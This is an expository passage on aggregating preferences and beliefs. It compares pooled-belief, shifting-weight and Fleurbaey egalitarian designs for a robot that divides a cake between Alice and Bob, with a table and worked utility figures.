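The robot that divides Alice and Bob's cake illustrates how the choice of design matters. Half a cake is again worth 20 to each of them and a whole cake is worth 30, and each is 90% sure of a different colour. The first design averages their beliefs to 50% for each colour and keeps equal weights. The second starts with equal weights and lets them shift. The third uses Fleurbaey's rule with square roots, which counts inequality against an outcome.

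| Design | What the robot does | Each expects, by own belief | Each expects, by pooled belief | If the cake is red: Alice, Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled belief, fixed equal weights | Always splits | 20 | 20 | 20, 20 |
| Own beliefs, shifting weights | Bets on the colour | 27 | 15 | 30, 0 |
| Ex post egalitarian rule | Always splits | 20 | 20 | 20, 20 |

The pooled design doesn't depend on getting the average right. Splitting the cake gives the higher total for either colour, so the robot would split it even if it relied entirely on Alice's forecast. The design with shifting weights looks best to Alice and Bob beforehand, but by the pooled belief it is worth less than a split, and it leaves one of them with nothing. Its main use is still to win over someone who would otherwise refuse to share the robot.

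The pooled and egalitarian designs agree here only because the second half of a cake is worth less than the first. If half a cake were worth 14, a split would total 28, and giving the whole cake to either person would total 30. The pooled robot would then no longer split the cake, and would rank both recipients equally. It could use the colour to decide, which would give Alice and Bob the bet they both want without lowering the total.

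The egalitarian robot would still split the cake, since Fleurbaey's rule scores two halves at 14 and a whole cake for one person at 7.5. Alice and Bob would each get 14, although the bet offers each of them an expected utility of 27 by their own belief and 15 by the pooled belief. If they are people, one might accept this loss so that neither is left without cake. But if they stand for two values of a single agent, nobody is left without cake either way, and the agent could already have included any wish for balance when it set the utilities.
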